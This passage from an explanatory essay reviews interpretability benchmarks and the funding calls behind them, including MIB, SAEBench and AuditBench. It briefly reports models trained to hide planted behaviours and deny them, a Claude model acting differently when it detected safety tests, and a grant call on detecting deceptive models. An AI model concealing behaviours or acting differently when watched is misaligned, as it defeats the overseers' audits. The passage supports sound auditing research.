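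The gaps between scores are now so large that the selected positions split almost all the attention equally. At the third letter, the head gives each of three positions a share of about 1/3 and writes 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3 in the fraction's place.

This is convenient for checking an interpretability method, but trained networks are messier. They probably use the same dimensions for several features, while Tracr gives each variable its own dimensions in every layer, even layers that don't use it. Circuits in language models also often raise or lower the probability of a word slightly, which RASP can't express. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". They add that some methods might depend on properties that only real networks have.

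They tried to make the networks more realistic by compressing them. The "x"-counting network worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A compressed network for sorting numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but the average similarity between its layers' outputs and the original's was only about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match in direction. The compiled network represented each position a number could move to separately, while the compressed one seems to have stored the position as a single quantity. The program was then no longer an exact answer key for how the network worked. Open Philanthropy wants benchmarks that leave more of a network's structure to training, and these have the same problem.

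### How the review compares with the call

The two texts agree on the main points but differ in what they ask people to do.

| Issue | Sharkey and colleagues | Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|
| Known correct answers | One thing to want from a benchmark | One of two suggested kinds of project |
| Practical usefulness | A way to validate explanations | A possible basis for a benchmark |
| Comparison with rival methods | The highest standard of validation | Required in a neighbouring area, not for benchmarks |
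| Artificial test networks | Warning that results may not carry over | Two optional criteria for making them realistic |
| Networks for everyone to study | Agree on model organisms | Create a wider range of reverse-engineered toy networks |
| Money | None on offer | Grants from a call expected to spend about $40 million |

The review and Open Philanthropy's call are most clearly in tension over shared networks. The review wants researchers to settle on a few, while Open Philanthropy worried that they were already fitting their methods too closely to the modular addition network. The two aims are compatible if the agreed set is varied enough. The review similarly warns that small toy models, or studies of how larger models do selected subtasks, could encourage methods that fail in settings that matter more for safety. It adds that studying model organisms alone might yield true statements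 about networks but no immediate practical benefit, and so calls for engineering work alongside it.

The journal version of the review adds that the field may never fully reverse-engineer very large networks, because the parts may be too complex or too numerous to be of much use. If so, Open Philanthropy's interest in "intermediate progress" looks sensible, since a benchmark that counted only complete explanations might never show any progress.

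The agreement between the texts would be stronger evidence if they came from separate groups. Open Philanthropy's passage on benchmarks does not cite the review, but each of the four works it cites for the lack of consensus shares at least one author with the review. Miller, Chughtai, Saunders, Goldowsky-Dill and Geiger all co-wrote the review, as did Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who worked on causal scrubbing and co-wrote InterpBench with Gupta and colleagues.

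There were links on the funder's side as well. Jake Mendel, who helped announce the call, had written a 2024 paper with three of the review's authors, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and Goldowsky-Dill, according to ML Anthology's *Bushnaq, Lucius* page. In another research area, Open Philanthropy also pointed applicants to a Schmidt Sciences call on AI safety. These links show that both texts drew on the same fairly small group of researchers, not that either borrowed from the other. The case for better tests therefore rests more on experiments such as Miller's than on the number of people who endorsed it.

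## Grants and benchmarks since the call

In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), chief executive Alexander Berger wrote that its spending on technical AI safety reached $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants, compared with $46 million the year before. Berger credited the call with contributing to the increase. Open Philanthropy had planned to award roughly $40 million through the call. The $157 million covers all technical safety grants, so it doesn't show how much was awarded through the call.

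In September 2026 the funder published larger figures, which cover security and fieldbuilding as well as technical research. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025 and an expected total of over $1 billion for 2026. Neither set of figures is broken down by research area, so they don't show how much went to interpretability benchmarks.

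The grants also got larger. In March, Berger described a choice between giving existing grantees more money and helping to create new organisations, which takes far more staff time per dollar at first but can bring benefits later. By September the funder was doing both. It had approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That was more than its technical safety total for 2025. Its staff had also recommended over $70 million across two years for Redwood Research, where Lawrence Chan and colleagues developed causal scrubbing. It had also launched Project Tailwind to find and fund people who want to start ambitious safety projects. The call, by comparison, had offered typical grants of $50,000 to $5 million. Coefficient Giving says staff time is now the main limit on its impact, which may make a small grant for a single benchmark less attractive.

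### Known grants for interpretability

Good Ventures lists a $743,500 gift to Stanford University, made on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, for interpretability research led by Christopher Potts. Potts co-wrote CausalGym, one of the benchmarks cited as examples in the call. Open Philanthropy's earlier grant to Atticus Geiger's group paid for course materials and a mentorship programme as well as research. In 2024 Open Philanthropy also recommended $1,095,017 over two years for David Bau's work on language models at Northeastern University, according to Longterm Wiki's *Northeastern University — Large Language Model Interpretability Research (2024)*. None of the three grant descriptions mentions the call or benchmarks.

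*MIB*, the broadest interpretability benchmark of 2025, acknowledges Open Philanthropy grants to four of its co-authors (Geiger, Bau, Yonatan Belinkov and Nikhil Prakash). It was released in April 2025, the month the call closed to new applicants, so it is very unlikely that the call funded it. AxBench and SAEBench can't be products of the call either, because AxBench came out in January 2025 and the funder was already recommending SAEBench in the call itself. The 2026 benchmarks came late enough for the call to have funded them, but timing alone is not evidence that it did.

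### The benchmarks of 2025

*AxBench* (2025) tests steering, or changing a model's activations as it runs to push its output towards a concept. With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a researcher might turn up a feature labelled "the sea" to try to make the model mention the sea in its answers. On the benchmark, even simple methods steered better than SAEs.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) published a partial rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?*. They chose and labelled SAE features with a supervised procedure, and the features then steered almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. This suggests that the dictionary held useful features and that the original test had picked or labelled them badly. The result only partly restores the case for SAEs, because much of their appeal is that they find features without supervision.

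*SAEBench* (2025) compares SAEs with one another on a wider set of tests. Some measure whether a few features are enough to detect a concept, or whether a written description of a feature is accurate. Others use the features to remove knowledge or a spurious correlation from the model. One checks for absorption, where a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one activates in its place.

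*MIB* compares a wider range of methods on four tasks: indirect object identification (IOI), two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. Its builders chose the first two because researchers had studied them heavily, and the last two, which had received less study, to help show whether earlier progress was real or came from tuning methods to familiar cases. The models range from the smallest GPT-2 to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Entrants submit their results for scoring on a private test set.

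In one track, methods look for circuits. Miller and colleagues had shown how much a circuit's score depends on the replacement values, so the team fixed the altered input that supplies those values for every example. The score starts from

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) ÷ (m(full model) − m(empty))

where m is the gap between the raw scores of two competing answers, and "empty" means the model with every component switched off. A circuit that behaves like the full model gets 1.

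The team measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and computes two scores from the resulting curve. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and is higher when the circuits include parts that help with the task. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and is lower when the circuits match the model, including parts that work against the right answer. If faithfulness is 0.5 over half the range of sizes and 1.5 over the other half, CPR is 1, the same as for a perfect copy, but CMD is 0.5 because none of the circuits were close to the model. Using separate scores removes some of the confusion in earlier work, where researchers had used one word for both goals.

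They also trained one network to follow a known IOI circuit, in the style of InterpBench, and checked how well each method recovered the circuit's connections. The results for that network agree poorly with those for GPT-2 on the same task.

| Method | Recovery of the known circuit (1 is perfect) | CMD on GPT-2 (0 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Patching every connection in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching with average values | 0.78 | 0.29 |
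| Integrated gradients on inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Integrated gradients on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |

Patching every connection in turn had the best score on GPT-2 but did worse than chance on the artificial network whose circuit is known. The team suggests that the method may have done worse because it is very slow and so was run on fewer examples. They also note that testing connections one at a time can miss what happens when several change together. One artificial network isn't enough to overturn the other results, but it is the only one in the benchmark where faithfulness scores can be checked against a known circuit, and those scores were a poor guide to how well a method recovered that circuit. Integrated gradients on inputs did best on average across the ordinary models.

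The other track tests methods for finding where a model stores a particular variable. For addition, the researchers wrote a program that carries the one. The carry is 1 for 17 + 25, which equals 42, and 0 for 30 + 47. Copying that 0 into the first sum makes the program output 32. A method proposes some features as the model's carry variable, and it scores a point if copying their values from the second sum to the first makes the model output 32 too.

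The best method, distributed alignment search, learns its features by training on the program's predictions. On RAVEL's questions about a city's continent, it matched the program on 75% of swaps in the model Gemma 2, averaged over layers. A learned selection of ordinary neurons matched it on 66%, and a learned selection of SAE features on 64%. The researchers expected the supervised method to score highest and treat its score as a target for the others.

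No method did well on the carry variable. Results for Gemma 2 were at chance, and the best layer in Llama reached 65%. The researchers concede that these models may not have a carry variable, or may store it in a form the methods can't find. A low score could therefore mean that the methods are weak or that the researchers guessed the wrong algorithm, and the benchmark cannot distinguish between the two.

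The first community competition on the benchmark drew three teams in the circuit track and one in the variable track, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). One team combined several circuit finders and raised the CPR for IOI on GPT-2 to 2.43, from 2.30 for the best earlier method. Another, led by Yaniv Nikankin, dropped connections whose estimated effect flipped between helpful and harmful when the data changed slightly. This worked well on most tasks, but on the multiple-choice questions in Llama its CMD was 0.45, against 0.09 for the best existing method. Nikankin and several of the organisers had also co-written the benchmark. By late 2025 the field had a common test, but few people outside the group that made it had taken part.

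### Known features and planted behaviours in 2026

InterpBench left out SAEs because each of its networks had too few features to need superposition. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, fill that gap with artificial activations made from known features. They argue that tests on real language models are too noisy to show whether a new SAE design is an improvement, and that earlier artificial datasets were too small and unrealistic. The features in their benchmark overlap, occur together and form hierarchies, as features in real models seem to.

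SAEs trained on these data had problems already known from language models, such as reconstructing activations well without learning good features. This is some evidence that the data are realistic enough to be useful. The researchers also found a new problem in one design, the Matching Pursuit SAE, which exploited noise from overlapping features to improve its reconstructions without learning the real features.

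*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more extreme case of the same failure. The researchers placed 3,200 random feature directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of features to find. Three popular designs accounted for 67% to 73% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the true features. A fourth, TopK, recovered nearly all of them in one version of the data, so the task was possible. Random directions are a crude model of what networks learn, and the exact scores may not carry over, but the experiment shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features.

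Chanin also used the SynthSAEBench data, whose true features are known, to check SAEBench's measures. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the data, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity. The comparison also included three deliberately broken SAEs, two with random weights and one with its feature directions shuffled, and a perfect SAE that recovers the true features exactly. A sound measure should rank the perfect SAE first and the broken ones last.

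Open Philanthropy wanted benchmarks where the goal is to identify a network's algorithm, but InterpBench scores only whether a method finds the right connections. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) extends InterpBench toward this goal by testing whether AI agents can explain circuits. The researchers point out that finding circuits is increasingly automatic, while explaining them still takes human work. They take the correct explanations from the programs that the networks follow, but no such programs are available for circuits in naturally trained models.

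*AuditBench* (2026) uses a different kind of ground truth, hidden behaviours that researchers trained into 56 language models. They also trained the models not to confess to these behaviours. They then gave an AI investigator different sets of tools and measured how often it discovered the behaviour. Tools that use a model's internals sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with black-box tools, especially ones that use other models to write varied prompts for the target. Some tools that had done well when tested on their own didn't improve the investigator's results. Behaviours planted by training on synthetic documents were easier to find than those planted by training on demonstrations.

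Coefficient Giving's two optional criteria, realistic internal structure and realistic algorithms, were meant for networks built around a known algorithm. Most of these benchmarks don't use such networks, but the criteria are still useful for comparing them.

| Benchmark | Internal structure | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| *AxBench* and *SAEBench* | Realistic, from ordinary training | Unknown |
| *MIB*, ordinary models | Realistic | Researchers' guess |
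| *MIB*, known-circuit network | Imposed by the builders | Known but simplified |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | Artificial activations with realistic overlaps; no network | None |
| *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* | Imposed, as in InterpBench | Known but simple |
| *AuditBench* | Mostly left to training | Unknown; only the behaviour is known |

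None of these benchmarks combines a realistic network with a known algorithm. Of those with built-in correct answers, AuditBench comes closest to leaving the structure "up to the model", as Open Philanthropy wanted. But it can do so only because it checks what the investigator says about the model's behaviour, not about how the model produces that behaviour.

### What a benchmark should reward

Researchers also disagree about what interpretability is for, and so about what a good score should mean. In their November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues call the two main positions pragmatic and ambitious.

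Neel Nanda and colleagues take the pragmatic view that researchers can make AI safer without fully understanding it. They think researchers should work on tasks that they can measure today and that stand in for the problems of future systems, using whichever method works best, whether or not it looks inside the model. The survey's example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that behaved differently when it detected signs of a safety test. Researchers suppressed this awareness by steering the model's activations, and could then observe its behaviour without needing to know how it recognised a test.

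Leo Gao defends the ambitious view that only a thorough account of a model's mechanisms can rule out hidden dangers. Barez and colleagues illustrate the worry with a hypothetical study that finds no circuit for deception in the 30% of a model's computation it covers, though one could be in the other 70%. Gao wants benchmarks to reward accurate descriptions of features and circuits that are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Because current methods do badly on strict tests, Gao proposes starting with looser ones and tightening them as methods improve. This is close to what Open Philanthropy meant by measuring "intermediate progress".

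Critics of the ambitious view reply that complete understanding of the largest models may be out of reach, and that partial understanding combined with good behavioural safeguards may be safe enough. Gao accepts that current tools fall far short of the goal. A weakness of the pragmatic approach is that an intervention nobody understands can stop working without warning. Barez and colleagues note that a steering method that reduces toxic language on a test set may fail on new slang or in another language.

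Pragmatic researchers could take the AuditBench result as a reason to audit models with black-box tools for now. Ambitious researchers could answer that good prompting can bring out the behaviours it tested, whereas the most worrying behaviour would never show up in a test. That objection is fair, but it is then up to ambitious researchers to build a test where looking inside the model succeeds and prompting fails. Until they do, the evidence from practical tasks favours the pragmatic view.

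Schmidt Sciences, for which Sharkey and colleagues wrote their 2025 review, invited proposals, due by 26 May 2026, for projects of $300,000 to $1 million that detect deceptive behaviour in language models or steer models away from it. It wants methods that beat the best alternatives that don't use a model's weights, and it excludes research on SAE training that doesn't measure the effect on monitoring or steering. It welcomes negative results showing that ordinary fine-tuning consistently works better. It describes the scheme as a pilot that could lead to a much larger investment.

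Schmidt Sciences' request is narrower and more demanding than Open Philanthropy's passage on benchmarks, which required no comparison with rival methods. But it still faces the problem of ground truth. Schmidt Sciences counts behaviour as deceptive when a model's words or actions conflict with what the model "internally represents to be true" or believes it would be best to do. Labelling a test case as deceptive therefore requires a claim about the model's internals. Researchers can get around this by training a model to lie about something it demonstrably knows, but then they have to show that the method also works on lies the model wasn't trained to tell.

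Barez and colleagues propose judging methods on five qualities at once: whether importance scores match real effects, how much of the behaviour an explanation covers, whether it holds up when conditions change slightly, whether the parts it names really cause the behaviour, and whether people can use it. For causes, they define a specificity score, which measures how far a circuit's effect is confined to the target behaviour, and scores for necessity and sufficiency:

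necessity = 1 − (performance without the circuit ÷ performance of the full model)

sufficiency = performance of the circuit alone ÷ performance of the full model

Suppose a model scores 4 on a task, the circuit alone also scores 4, and the model with the circuit removed scores 3. Sufficiency is 1 but necessity is only 0.25, which suggests that the model has another way of doing the task. Measuring sufficiency alone would not have revealed this. To test whether an explanation is useful to people, the researchers would compare how well people predict the model's behaviour with and without it.

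They classify MIB, AxBench, RAVEL and SAEBench all as tests of causes, which leaves the other four qualities less well covered. They also admit that their thresholds may be arbitrary, that studies with people are expensive, and that measuring all five qualities could cost too much for large projects. Nobody has yet turned the framework into shared benchmarks.

They write that in late 2026 the field still lacks widely accepted standards, much as the funder had complained in early 2025. Their suggestions include artificial tasks with known circuits and small models with known mechanisms, which the call had also sought. They go further than the call in asking whether a network's mechanism always has one objectively correct explanation. Their evidence includes studies by Chughtai, Stander and Wu of small networks trained on group operations. Stander's team argued that Chughtai's explanation was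 incomplete, and Wu's team later found both explanations incomplete and offered a broader one that included them. A benchmark that used Chughtai's explanation as its answer key would have marked the later ones wrong.
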